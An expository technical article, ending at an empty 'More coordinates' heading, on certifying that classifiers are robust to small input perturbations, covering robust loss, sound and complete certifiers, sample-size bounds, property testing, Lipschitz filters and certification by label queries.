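# Certifying that a classifier is robust: property testing, statistical tests and formal proofs

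## What it means to certify that a classifier is robust

Robustness certification means guaranteeing that small changes to a classifier's input will not change the label it assigns. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters, called weights, that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. In 2013 two research groups independently reported that a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can change the label a trained classifier gives it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

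*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial examples take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless the change to the input is large. A network can therefore pass any amount of testing with random noise and still fail against someone who searches for an adversarial example. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, safety arguments based on average behaviour do not give high assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

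### Perturbation sets and robust loss

A claim of robustness has to state which changes to an input it covers. The input's perturbation set consists of the unaltered input and every altered version that the claim covers. Most work uses all points within some distance ε of the input, and measures distance in one of three ways. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of two points, the l2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. If one coordinate moves by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the point has moved 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity. In two dimensions, the points within ε form a diamond in l1, a circle in l2 and a square in l-infinity (Li, Xie and Li, *SoK*, 2020).

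A radius is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to. A common l-infinity limit for images is 8/256, or about 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel value can change by that much at once, so for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the largest allowed change has an l2 length of about 1.7.

A classifier is robust at a point if it gives every member of the point's perturbation set the same label as the point itself. The inputs where this fails make up the margin area, which lies along the boundaries between labels. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, combine the margin area with ordinary mistakes. They call the set of labelled inputs that the classifier gets wrong the error region, and they write the robust loss as

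robust loss = P(error region ∪ margin area),

where P is the probability under the distribution that the user's data comes from. An input counts against the classifier if the label is wrong, if a permitted change would alter the label, or both.

The robust loss depends on how much the mislabelled data and the margin area overlap, so measuring error and fragility separately is not enough to determine it. Ashtiani and colleagues show this with two classifiers on a set of seven possible inputs. Each classifier mislabels a third of the data and has a margin area that holds a third of the data. For one classifier, the mislabelled data and the margin area coincide, so its robust loss is 1/3. For the other, they overlap only in part, and its robust loss is 1/2.

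This definition concerns whether the predicted label stays the same, and it does not use the true label of an altered input. Even a perfect classifier can therefore have positive robust loss if the true label changes inside the perturbation set (a few extra pixels may turn a handwritten 1 into a 7). One could instead count only the altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but that requires the true label of every altered input, which a sample of labelled data does not supply. Another consequence of the definition, which Brau and colleagues point out, is that if a classifier is wrong at a point, a certificate there guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

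### One input, most inputs, every input

People use the phrase "certified robust" for at least three different claims:

- the classifier is robust at one particular input;
- the classifier is robust on a stated share of a user's data;
- the classifier is robust at every possible input.

A classifier that assigns more than one label cannot be robust at every input if its domain is connected (not split into separate pieces). Suppose it gives label A at one point and label B at another, and every point on the straight line between them is a possible input. If we move along the line in steps no longer than ε, the label must change between the start and end of some step. Those two points lie within ε of each other and have different labels, so the classifier is not robust at either. The argument works for any radius ε above zero. It also works on connected domains that don't contain the whole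 line, because any two points in such a domain are linked by a chain of points, each within ε of the next.

The argument works only if a chain of allowed perturbations connects the possible inputs. If the inputs lay in two clusters a distance of 1 apart, a classifier could give each cluster its own label and be robust everywhere for any ε below 1. The argument also applies to inputs with categorical features if the perturbation set includes changing any single feature, because a chain of one-feature changes then links any two inputs.

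Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the impossibility for real-valued inputs and illustrate it with a classifier of one variable. Standard software, given five training points between 0 and 1, produced a rule that switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.6946. The rule is robust at the training point 0.7 for any radius up to about 0.0054, but at the switching point it is not robust for any radius. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, and that competition results that list networks as robust at sampled inputs are wrong.

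That conclusion is too strong. It holds against the claim about every input, which is how Izza and Marques-Silva read the definition of certified robustness that they take from earlier work. But a bad point at 0.6946 does not affect the guarantee at 0.7, where every input within 0.005 receives label 1. It also barely weakens the claim about a share of the data. At radius 0.005 the margin area of their classifier is an interval of length 0.01, so if the data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier would be robust on 99% of it. Their argument about the data distribution is stronger. A distribution makes some inputs unlikely without ruling them out. A claim about 99% of the data also covers only the distribution it assumes, and a user who has estimated that distribution from limited data may have estimated it badly.

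Letting a classifier abstain also makes a version of the claim about every input possible. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output that means "abstain" and requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one. A user can get this from an existing classifier by releasing a label only when a certifier confirms robustness at radius ε/2. Half the radius is enough because the midpoint of two inputs within ε of each other lies within ε/2 of each. If both labels are released, the midpoint must share each of them, so the two labels agree. The resulting classifier abstains near its boundaries. A classifier that always abstained would meet the requirement, so one also has to count how many inputs it labels correctly.

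### Sound and complete certifiers

A certificate is a guarantee, absolute or with a stated confidence, that a robustness claim holds. Some certifiers take an input and a radius and report whether the classifier is robust there. Others take only the input and return a certified radius, a distance within which the label cannot change. A certifier of the first kind can also find a certified radius by binary search if it is complete (defined below) and the range of inputs is bounded.

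A certifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it classifies every input as robust or non-robust. Soundness makes a certificate worth having, but it is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. When a sound but incomplete certifier fails to certify an input, the user cannot tell whether the input is non-robust or the method is too imprecise to prove it robust. Li and colleagues also distinguish certifiers whose soundness is probabilistic. For instance, such a certifier may withhold the certificate from a non-robust input with probability at least 99.9% over its own random draws.

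A network may be very robust even when there is no practical way to prove it. Having an exact certificate at every point does not make a classifier robust either, because the certified radii may be too small to protect against anything.

A failed attack shows only that one search found no label change. It is not a certificate, because an untried perturbation in the set may still change the label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers who know the whole network. They broke six completely and one partially with better-designed attacks.

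### A worked example

Linear classifiers are the simplest case in which a certificate is exact. For example, a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and offset −5 computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and returns label 1 if the score is zero or more, and label 0 otherwise. At the input (3, 2) the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the label is 1.

How far can the input move before the label changes? The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights, and along that direction each unit of l2 distance lowers it by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score therefore reaches zero after a distance of 12/5 = 2.4, at the point (1.56, 0.08). No other direction gets there sooner. The general formula, which Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, give for any classifier of this form, is

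radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

with w the weights, b the offset and x the input.

The radius of 2.4 is sound, because no input within that distance receives label 0. It is also complete, as Jin and colleagues use the term for radii, because any larger radius includes an input with label 0. Both statements assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

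The radius depends on how distance is measured. In l-infinity, both coordinates can change by the full distance, so each unit of distance lowers the score by up to 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 12/7, or about 1.71. In l1, changing only the second coordinate lowers the score fastest, by 4 per unit, so the radius is 12/4 = 3.

### What the user has to work with

The calculation above needed the classifier's weights, which many users do not have. Ashtiani and colleagues consider a user who has bought or borrowed a classifier from a third party, has no particular reason to trust that party, and can only submit inputs and read the labels returned. They contrast this user with people who can modify the classifier or train a new one. A user's level of access determines which methods they can use and which classifier the resulting guarantee applies to.

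| What the user has | What it allows | Which classifier the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Submitting inputs and reading labels (label queries) | The classifier as supplied |
| Weight access | Computing proofs from the architecture and parameters | The classifier as supplied |
| Freedom to wrap the model | Adding noise and taking a vote, or abstaining near boundaries | The wrapped classifier |
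| Control of training | Choosing the design, data and training objective so that proofs become easy and radii large | The newly trained classifier |

These levels are not strictly ordered, because someone with no access to the weights may still be free to wrap the model in another procedure. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label, which requires only label queries. The certificate then applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. The original may be as fragile as before, which matters if anyone still uses it without the wrapper.

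Controlling how a classifier is trained does not by itself produce a certificate either. Adversarial training, which fits a network to adversarial examples generated during training, tends to make the network harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee because it only approximates the worst permitted change at each step.

### Confidence, and why robust loss is harder to estimate than error

A user who wants to know how a classifier will do on future data has to generalise from a sample. For ordinary error this is easy, even with black-box access. The user draws n labelled inputs at random, submits each one, and counts the share that the classifier gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this share is likely to stray from the true error rate:

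P(|observed error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Suppose the user wants an estimate within 0.05 of the true value at 95% confidence. Setting t = 0.05 and requiring the right-hand side to be at most 0.05 gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8, so 738 labelled samples are enough. The 95% describes the sampling procedure, so if many users each drew their own 738 inputs, at most about one in twenty would get an estimate off by 0.05 or more.

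Tightening the precision takes many more samples than raising the confidence. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the required number of samples from 738 to 1,060, while going from a precision of 0.05 to 0.01 at 95% confidence raises it from 738 to 18,445. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of input coordinates. The bound assumes that the samples are independent and come from the distribution the user cares about, and that nobody used them to train or select the classifier.

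The same arithmetic would work for robust loss, and 738 samples would again be enough, if the user could tell whether each sampled input falls in the error region or the margin area. One query is enough to check for an error, since the user just compares the returned label with the true one. But whether an input lies in the margin area depends on every member of its perturbation set, and a ball around a point in continuous space has infinitely many. A query that returns a different label for one member shows that the input is in the margin area, but a query that returns the same label rules out only that member. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a few well-chosen queries are enough for some families of classifier, and that no fixed number is enough for others.

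Even when nobody can compute the robust loss directly, two measurements can bound robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust loss. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified at the stated radius. If the certifier is sound, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy on the test inputs. Empirical robust accuracy, the share that stay correctly classified under a stated set of attacks, is an upper bound. Suppose that on 738 samples the certified accuracy is 70% and the empirical robust accuracy is 80%. Allowing 5 percentage points for sampling error, the true robust accuracy is at least 65% and at most 85%, each with 95% confidence. More samples would shrink the 5-point allowances, but only a tighter certifier or a stronger attack would close the 10-point gap between the two measurements.

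## Property testing and how robustness fits it

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much an algorithm can learn about a very large object from a few queries. The object might be a graph with millions of nodes or a function with too many inputs to list. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan gave the standard definition for functions in 1996, in work on checking whether programs compute what they should. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron extended the idea to graphs in 1998 and connected it to machine learning, where a test that uses a few queries can show whether a family of models is worth fitting before anyone collects the labels needed to fit it.

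The tester can access the object only through an oracle, which returns one piece of information per query. If the object is a function f, the tester submits an input x and the oracle returns f(x). A user with black-box access to a classifier queries it in the same way. A tester's query complexity is the number of queries it makes in the worst case.

A few queries cannot settle exactly whether f has a property, because f might violate it only at an input that the tester never submits. Property testing therefore relaxes the question. The distance between two functions is the probability that they disagree on a random input, and a function is η-far from a property if its distance from every function with the property is at least η. A property tester must do two things:

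- accept every function that has the property, with probability at least 2/3;
- reject every function that is η-far from the property, with probability at least 2/3.

Either answer is acceptable for a function that lacks the property but is close to having it.

A tester has one-sided error if it always accepts functions with the property, so a rejection proves that the property fails. A tester with two-sided error can be wrong in either direction. The exact success probability of 2/3 matters little, because the user can raise it by repeating the test. With one-sided error, five independent runs reduce the chance of missing a far function from 1/3 to 1/243, since one rejection is enough. With two-sided error, the user takes a majority vote, and by Hoeffding's inequality 83 runs are enough to bring the error probability below 1%.

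### The linearity test

The standard example, which predates the general definition, is a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1990 for whether a function from n bits to one bit is linear. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition is bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of the input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

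One round of the test draws x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y). A linear function always passes, so the error is one-sided. The harder part is to show that a function far from linear often fails. For each linear function L, let c(L) = 1 − 2·(distance between f and L). Fourier analysis supplies two facts: the squares of the c(L) add up to 1, and one round passes with probability ½ + ½·Σc(L)³. If c* is the largest of the c(L), then Σc(L)³ ≤ c*·Σc(L)² = c*, and therefore

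P(one round passes) ≤ ½ + ½·c* = 1 − (distance from f to the nearest linear function).

For example, the function that returns 1 only when its first two bits are both 1 differs from the all-zero function on a quarter of inputs, and no linear function is closer. The bound implies that each round rejects it with probability at least 25%, and the actual probability is 37.5%.

If f is at least 1% away from linear, it passes all 300 rounds with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 300 rounds take 900 queries, whether f has a hundred input bits (about 10³⁰ possible inputs) or a million.

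Passing the test does not guarantee that f is correct at any particular input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld addressed this with self-correction. Suppose f disagrees with a linear function L on 1% of inputs. To get a value at x, the user draws a random z and computes f(x + z) + f(z). Each query on its own is uniformly random, so both answers agree with L at least 98% of the time, and their sum is then L(x). This works at every x, including one chosen by an adversary, but it gives the value of L, which may differ from f(x).

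### Which inputs the tester may query

Testers in the standard model can query any input and know the distribution that defines distance. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) objects that arbitrary queries often make no sense in machine learning. Researchers can test a patient in their database for a disease, but they cannot find out whether the patient would still have it with a different height or family history. The paper proposes active testing, in which the tester receives a large pool of random unlabelled inputs and may query only inputs from the pool. A passive tester cannot choose which inputs to query and receives the label of every random input it draws. A distribution-free tester may query any input but does not know the distribution, and the samples it draws are counted along with its queries.

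The table compares the four models on two properties. A union of d intervals is a function on the line from 0 to 1 that returns 1 on at most d separate intervals. A dictator function always returns the same one of its n input bits. "Constant" means the number of queries depends only on η.

| Model | Inputs the tester may query | Union of d intervals | Dictator function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any | Constant | Constant |
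| Distribution-free | Any, plus paid samples from an unknown distribution | At least order √d | Constant |
| Active | Only those in a random pool | Constant | At least order log n |
| Passive | Only random ones, all labelled | At least order √d | At least order log n |

A free pool helps in testing for intervals. Testing for dictators benefits when the tester can query any input it chooses. The linearity test shows why this can matter, since it needs three related inputs, x, y and x + y, and a pool of a million random 100-bit strings contains such a triple with probability below one in a trillion.

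A robustness test also needs a data point together with altered versions of it, and in high dimensions a random pool almost never contains these. But a classifier can be run on any input, so the tester can create the altered versions and query them. More often, the user's problem is not knowing the data distribution, which makes the distribution-free model the closest fit. *Testable Testing* (2026) studies an intermediate model called distribution-robust testing. Its testers need fewer queries than distribution-free ones, and often no more than testers designed for one known distribution. One exception is testing whether a function of n bits is monotone, which takes at least about 2 to the power n^(1/4) queries in this model.

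Two more variants are tolerant testing and distance approximation. A tolerant tester must accept functions within some small distance of the property, not only those that have it exactly. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) gives the example of a function that consists of 10,000 intervals but is very close to a union of 100. A user would want to know that 100 intervals are good enough, but an ordinary tester for unions of 100 intervals isn't guaranteed to accept the function. Distance approximation goes further and estimates the distance to the property within a stated error. For unions of d intervals, Blum and Hu estimate this distance to within η using about 1/η⁶ label queries (up to a logarithmic factor), regardless of d and even when the distribution is unknown.

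### Robustness as a property

To test robustness, we have to choose an object, a property and a distance. It does not work to take the classifier as the object, "robust at every input" as the property, and the share of labels that would have to change as the distance, though this is the obvious choice. On a connected domain, only constant classifiers are robust at every input, so the distance is just the share of inputs that do not receive the most common label. A classifier that splits the data evenly between two labels would be 1/2-far from robust even if only a millionth of the data lay in its margin area.

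Balcan and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested whether positive and negative examples lie at least a distance γ apart. In their example, inputs between 0 and 1 are labeled negative below 1/2 and positive from 1/2 upwards, and almost no data falls between 1/2 and 1/2 + γ. The data nearly has the property, but achieving it by changing only the labels would require relabeling almost half the data. They solve this by treating the function and the data distribution as one object and letting the distribution change too.

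The same solution works for robustness:

- the object is the classifier together with the user's data distribution;
- the property is that the margin area has probability zero;
- the distance is the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move to give the classifier the property.

This distance equals the probability of the margin area, because moving all of that probability out of the area is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. A tester for robustness must therefore accept when the margin area has probability zero and reject when it has probability η or more.

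Balcan and colleagues' tester for the distance-γ property comes close to a robustness test, and its limits are informative. It cuts the input space into small regions, checks that the labels within each region mostly agree, and then compares labels between neighbouring regions. It needs only about 1/η labels. The number of unlabelled examples, however, grows like 1/(γ^(2d)·η²) for d coordinates, so with ten coordinates and γ = 0.1 the first factor alone is 10²⁰. The tester also needs some slack in the radius: it separates data with margin γ from data far from having a slightly smaller margin. Balcan and colleagues prove that slack is unavoidable for testers that see only a reasonable number of sampled points. (Certification by label queries uses a similar relaxation, called tolerant certification.)

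Even with enough data, their tester would not establish robustness to adversarial examples, because it compares data points only with other data points, and an attacker can submit an altered input that the data distribution would never produce.

### Testing with 300 inputs

Suppose some procedure can decide, for any single input, whether it lies in the margin area. A tester then draws m inputs independently from the user's distribution, applies the procedure to each, and accepts only if none of them is vulnerable. If the margin area has probability 1% or more, each draw misses it with probability at most 0.99, so

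P(no vulnerable input among m) ≤ 0.99^m.

At m = 300 the right-hand side is 0.049, so a user who finds no vulnerable input among 300 can rule out a margin area of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a margin area of η or more at this confidence takes about 3/η inputs, so 3,000 are enough for 0.1%. As with ordinary error, the number of inputs needed does not depend on the size of the network.

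This takes far fewer samples than estimating the margin area to within one percentage point, which needs the 18,445 calculated earlier. But the 300-input test is not tolerant. A classifier with a margin area of 0.5% fails it 78% of the time, despite being under the 1% limit. A user who wants to pass such classifiers could draw 4,000 inputs and accept the classifier if at most 29 are vulnerable. With this rule, the chance of rejecting a classifier with a margin area of 0.5% is below 5%, and so is the chance of accepting one with a margin area of 1%.

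All of this assumed a procedure that decides whether an input is in the margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a fixed number of label queries cannot always decide this. Querying random members of the perturbation set is a poor substitute. For example, an input to a linear classifier on 3,072 coordinates is in the margin area if its l2 distance from the boundary is half the permitted radius, but a random point within the permitted radius of that input has a different label with probability below 10⁻¹⁹¹.

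An imperfect procedure can still support a conclusion if we know which way it errs. A sound certifier never certifies a vulnerable input, so 300 certified inputs give the same guarantee as before. With an attack, the conclusion depends on how often the attack succeeds at vulnerable inputs. If it finds a label change at each vulnerable input with probability at least 1/2, then 300 failed attacks rule out a margin area of 2%. If the probability is only 1/10, they rule out 10%. Users rarely know this probability, and without it they can't use failed attacks to bound the margin area.

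Cryptographic backdoors also limit what a tester can do. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) recalls a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that an adversary can plant a backdoor in a classifier that lets them control its output through a tiny change to the input. The user has no feasible way to tell that the classifier is compromised. No efficient tester can therefore reliably accept a clean, robust classifier and reject its backdoored copy, since such a tester would detect the backdoor. A guarantee against a malicious supplier requires another approach, such as modifying the classifier.

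Even a perfect membership procedure would not guarantee that the classifier is robust at a particular input. If a group of patients makes up 0.5% of the data, the classifier could be vulnerable on every one of them and still pass the 300-input test 22% of the time. An attacker who can choose which input to alter will look for one in the margin area, even if such inputs are rare in the data.

### Lipschitz testing and local filters

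Some properties of a whole function do imply a guarantee at each point. A function is c-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most c for each unit of distance the input moves. Suppose a classifier computes a score and returns label 1 when the score is zero or more. If the score function is c-Lipschitz and the score at x is s, the label cannot change within a distance |s|/c of x. The linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is 5-Lipschitz in l2 distance and has a score of 12 at (3, 2), which gives a radius of 12/5 = 2.4, as computed earlier.

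Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023) note in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a function on a finite grid has Lipschitz constant at most c, even given the circuit that computes the function. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. A Lipschitz tester only has to accept Lipschitz functions and reject those far from every Lipschitz function. If it accepts, the score function is probably close to a Lipschitz one, but the radius |s|/c may be wrong at inputs where the two differ.

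A local Lipschitz filter deals with this by changing the answers. The user submits an input x, and the filter looks up the original function f at some inputs it selects and returns g(x). The function g is Lipschitz except with a small probability over the filter's random seed. For a fixed seed, all answers come from the same g, regardless of the order of the queries. If f is already Lipschitz, the filter returns f(x). If not, the filters built by Lange, Linder and colleagues keep the distance from f to g to at most twice the distance from f to the nearest Lipschitz function.

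Lipschitz filters were developed partly for data privacy. An analyst sends a program to be run on sensitive records, and the data holder adds random noise to the result in proportion to the program's Lipschitz constant. If the analyst understates the constant, the noise is too small and private information leaks. A filter enforces the claimed constant, so the data holder need not trust the analyst. A user with a classifier from an untrusted supplier could likewise apply a filter to the classifier's score. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, the filtered score is 1-Lipschitz and runs from 0 to 4, and label 1 means a score of 2 or more. Any input that scores 4 then keeps its label under any two bit flips. The guarantee covers the filtered classifier, not the original.

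The filters' running time limits this idea. For functions of d bits with values between 0 and R, one of the filters takes time d^O(R) per query, and Lange, Linder and colleagues prove that any such filter needs at least (d/R)^Ω(R) lookups on some functions. The running time grows polynomially in d when R is small and fixed, but exponentially when R is proportional to d. Their filters also yield the first nontrivial tolerant tester for the Lipschitz property, which makes about 2^√d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 3,072 bits, that is more than 10¹⁶ queries.

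Filters also need numerical scores, which label queries do not supply. Randomised smoothing, another way of modifying the function, needs only labels. Designers who control the architecture can instead build networks with a known Lipschitz bound, which removes the need to test for one.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) applies local correction directly to robustness. Its corrector compares an input's label with the labels of randomly perturbed copies. If more than 80% of the random perturbations change the label, the corrector treats the input as part of a small island, a region labelled differently from its surroundings, and flips the label. If less than 10% change it, the input is certain to be robust after correction. The corrector is the last step of a training algorithm that competes with the best linear classifier, and it relies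 on linear classifiers having no such islands. It can destroy a classifier of another shape. For example, if label 1 occupies only a thin band between two parallel boundaries, the corrector erases the band and the classifier becomes constant.

The closest match to a property tester for robustness is a model called testable sanitization, which Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan describe in their discussion of related work from 2026. The algorithm receives samples from the data distribution and a classifier whose supplier claims that its margin area is small. It must either reject the classifier or produce a nearby one whose margin area is small, and it must accept whenever the claim is true. This resembles a tester combined with a filter, and it works without assumptions about the data distribution. The main drawback is that the radius shrinks by a factor of √d for d coordinates. For a colour image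 of 32 by 32 pixels the factor is about 55, so a claimed l2 radius of 0.5 would become a guarantee of roughly 0.009.

### Querying the weights

A user with weight access can query the network's parameters instead of its outputs. Czumaj and Sohler (2025) set up property testing for this case in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, where each query reveals one weight. Their basic network takes n bits as input, passes them through one hidden layer of m nodes, and returns one bit. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU).

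One definition of distance for networks uses two parameters. A network is (η, δ)-close to computing a function if changing at most a share η of the weights in each layer can produce a network that disagrees with the function on a uniformly random input with probability at most δ. Otherwise it is (η, δ)-far.

Their main example is the function that returns 0 on every input. They prove that deciding exactly whether a network computes this function is NP-hard, even for networks with only three hidden nodes. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each input bit determines whether one number is in the first group. Two hidden nodes impose a penalty that grows with the gap between the group's sum and half the total, and the third adds a small bonus that exceeds the penalty only when the gap is zero. For the list 3, 5, 8, the network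 outputs 1 when the first group is {3, 5}, because 3 + 5 = 8, which is half the total. Anyone who could always tell whether such a network ever outputs 1 could solve the splitting problem.

Answering the relaxed question takes far fewer queries. Czumaj and Sohler's tester samples some input nodes and some hidden nodes, reads the weights between them, and checks whether this small subnetwork, with a suitable adjustment at the output, computes the zero function. If the full network is far from the zero function, some input gives it a large positive output, which the tester can still detect in the sample. The tester needs about 1/η⁶ queries, up to logarithmic factors, however large the network is. Czumaj and Sohler extend the result to networks with several hidden layers and outputs, and to all near-constant functions, which give the same output on every input except all zeros.

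These bounds are of theoretical interest only, at least for now. With two hidden layers, several outputs and η = 0.1, testing takes on the order of 10³³ queries, and the theorem applies only to layers with more than 10¹⁰ nodes. For any network in use, reading every weight takes fewer queries.

The weight tester can still detect networks that testing with random inputs would miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester recognises as far from the zero function, but for which random sampling would need exponentially many inputs to find one that makes the network output 1. The result depends on measuring mistakes under the uniform distribution. If the distribution is unknown, any tester for the zero function needs at least order n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, which is nearly as many as there are input bits. In the simplest version of the proof, each input that shows the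 network is not the zero function switches on a hidden pair of input nodes, and a tester has to examine about √n nodes to find a pair.

Czumaj and Sohler mention adversarial attacks as part of their motivation, but they test which function a network computes, not whether it is robust to changes in the input. Their notion of distance would not suit robustness either, because they prove that every sufficiently large network is close to computing either the zero function or the function that returns 1 on everything except all zeros. The zero function is robust everywhere, and the other function differs from a constant at a single input. With 3,072 input bits, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, every network of their basic type with at least ten hidden nodes therefore counts as close to a perfectly robust one. A robustness tester based on this distance could accept all of them without making a query.

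## Theorems on certifying with label queries

The 300-input test needs a procedure that decides whether a given input lies in the margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues study when label queries can provide such a procedure. In their model, the user knows that the supplied classifier belongs to a particular class, such as all half-planes, but not which member of the class it is. The user draws unlabelled inputs from their own data distribution, makes label queries, and estimates the robust loss. The class is certifiable for a given kind of perturbation set if some algorithm estimates the robust loss to within η with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class and every data distribution. The numbers of sampled inputs and queries may depend only on η and δ.

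Unlabelled inputs are not enough to estimate a classifier's robust loss. A classifier that always returns label 1 has an empty margin area, and its robust loss is the share of the data whose true label is 0, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone. The positive results below hold if the sample comes with true labels, or if the user only wants the probability of the margin area. The impossibility results hold with or without true labels in the sample, because they use data with a single known label.

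The paper's main text does not use the vocabulary of property testing, but its algorithm has the same access as a distribution-free tester. The algorithm returns an estimate instead of accepting or rejecting, so the task is closest to distance approximation.

The main difference is that a property tester must work for any function, whereas a certifier in this model is promised that the classifier belongs to the class and can return anything if it does not. The user could not rule out a wrong answer by first testing whether the classifier is a half-plane, because a classifier that passes may still differ from a half-plane at a few inputs inside the perturbation sets. *Testable Testing* handles a promise about the data distribution more cautiously. Its testers must answer correctly if the promise holds and may abstain if it does not.

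### Half-planes and corner queries

A half-plane classifier is a linear classifier on two coordinates. Suppose the perturbation set consists of all points within l1 distance 1 of the input, which form a diamond with four corners. A linear score reaches its highest and lowest values over the diamond at corners, so if any point in the diamond has a different label from the input, some corner does too. Querying the input and the four corners is therefore enough to determine whether the input is in the margin area.

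For example, take the rule "label 1 if x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 0" and the input (1, 0.25). The user does not know the rule and sees only these labels:

| Queried point | Score (hidden from the user) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25), the input | 1.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0.25) | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1.25) | 3.5 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | −0.5 | 0 |

The last corner has a different label, so the input is in the margin area. If all five labels had been 1, the user would have proved that the classifier is robust at that input. The user can estimate the robust loss to within 0.05 at 95% confidence with 738 labelled inputs and 3,690 queries.

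### Why l2 discs defeat exact certification

If we replace the diamond with a disc of l2 radius 1, half-planes are no longer certifiable. Suppose all the data lies at the origin with true label 1, and the classifier assigns label 1 to x when p·x + 1 is at least 0, where p is a point in the plane. The boundary is at distance 1/‖p‖ from the origin, so the robust loss is 1 if p lies outside the unit circle and 0 otherwise. The certifier therefore has to determine whether p lies outside the circle.

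A query at x reveals the sign of p·x + 1, so the certifier learns which side of a certain line p lies on. Suppose an opponent chooses each answer as the query arrives, and the answers only have to be consistent with some half-plane. At the start, p could be close to any point on the circle. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so at least one side of each new line contains an arc of positive length that p could still be close to. The opponent gives the answer that keeps this arc. However many queries the certifier makes, such an arc remains, and p could lie just inside or just outside the circle there. The robust loss could therefore be 0 or 1, and any estimate is off by at least 1/2 in one of the two cases.

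Ashtiani and colleagues prove this for deterministic certifiers and leave randomised ones to future work, but a small change to the argument covers both. A deterministic certifier with a fixed budget has only finitely many possible queries across all sequences of answers, so the corresponding lines cross the circle at finitely many points. A random point on the circle avoids all of them with probability 1. Two classifiers, one with p slightly inside the circle at that point and the other with p slightly outside, then give the certifier the same answers. A randomised certifier is a random choice among deterministic ones, so we can make the two classifiers' answers identical in 99% of runs by moving them close enough together. The certifier then cannot have a probability above 51% of being right on each classifier.

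The proof relies on data that lies almost exactly one radius from the boundary. If a half-plane's boundary is clearly nearer or farther than that, a finite number of queries is enough. But that number grows without limit as the distance approaches one radius, so no number of queries fixed in advance is enough for the whole class.

### Tolerant certification

Ashtiani and colleagues therefore relax the goal. A tolerant certifier works with two perturbation sets, such as discs of radius 1 and 1 + γ, and its estimate has to lie between the robust losses for the two discs, give or take η. If an input is robust at radius 1 but not at radius 1 + γ, the certifier may count it either way. (In tolerant property testing, by contrast, the slack is in how much of the data may violate the property.)

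Half-planes are tolerantly certifiable. The certifier surrounds each sampled input with a regular polygon that contains the smaller disc and fits inside the larger one, then queries the polygon's vertices. If the label changes in the smaller disc, it changes in the polygon and therefore at a vertex. If the label changes at a vertex, it changes inside the larger disc.

A regular polygon with n sides that touch the unit circle has its vertices at distance 1/cos(π/n) from the centre. This distance is 1.110 with seven sides and 1.082 with eight, so γ = 0.1 requires 8 vertices. For γ = 0.01, 23 are required. The number of vertices grows like π/√(2γ), so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about three times as many queries. For 738 inputs, querying each input and its surrounding vertices takes 6,642 queries for γ = 0.1 and 17,712 for γ = 0.01.

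The tolerance adds little error when little data lies in the ambiguous zone. For example, if 4% of a user's data lies between 1 and 1.1 from the boundary, the two robust losses differ by at most four percentage points, so the estimate is off by at most that much plus the sampling error.

### More coordinates

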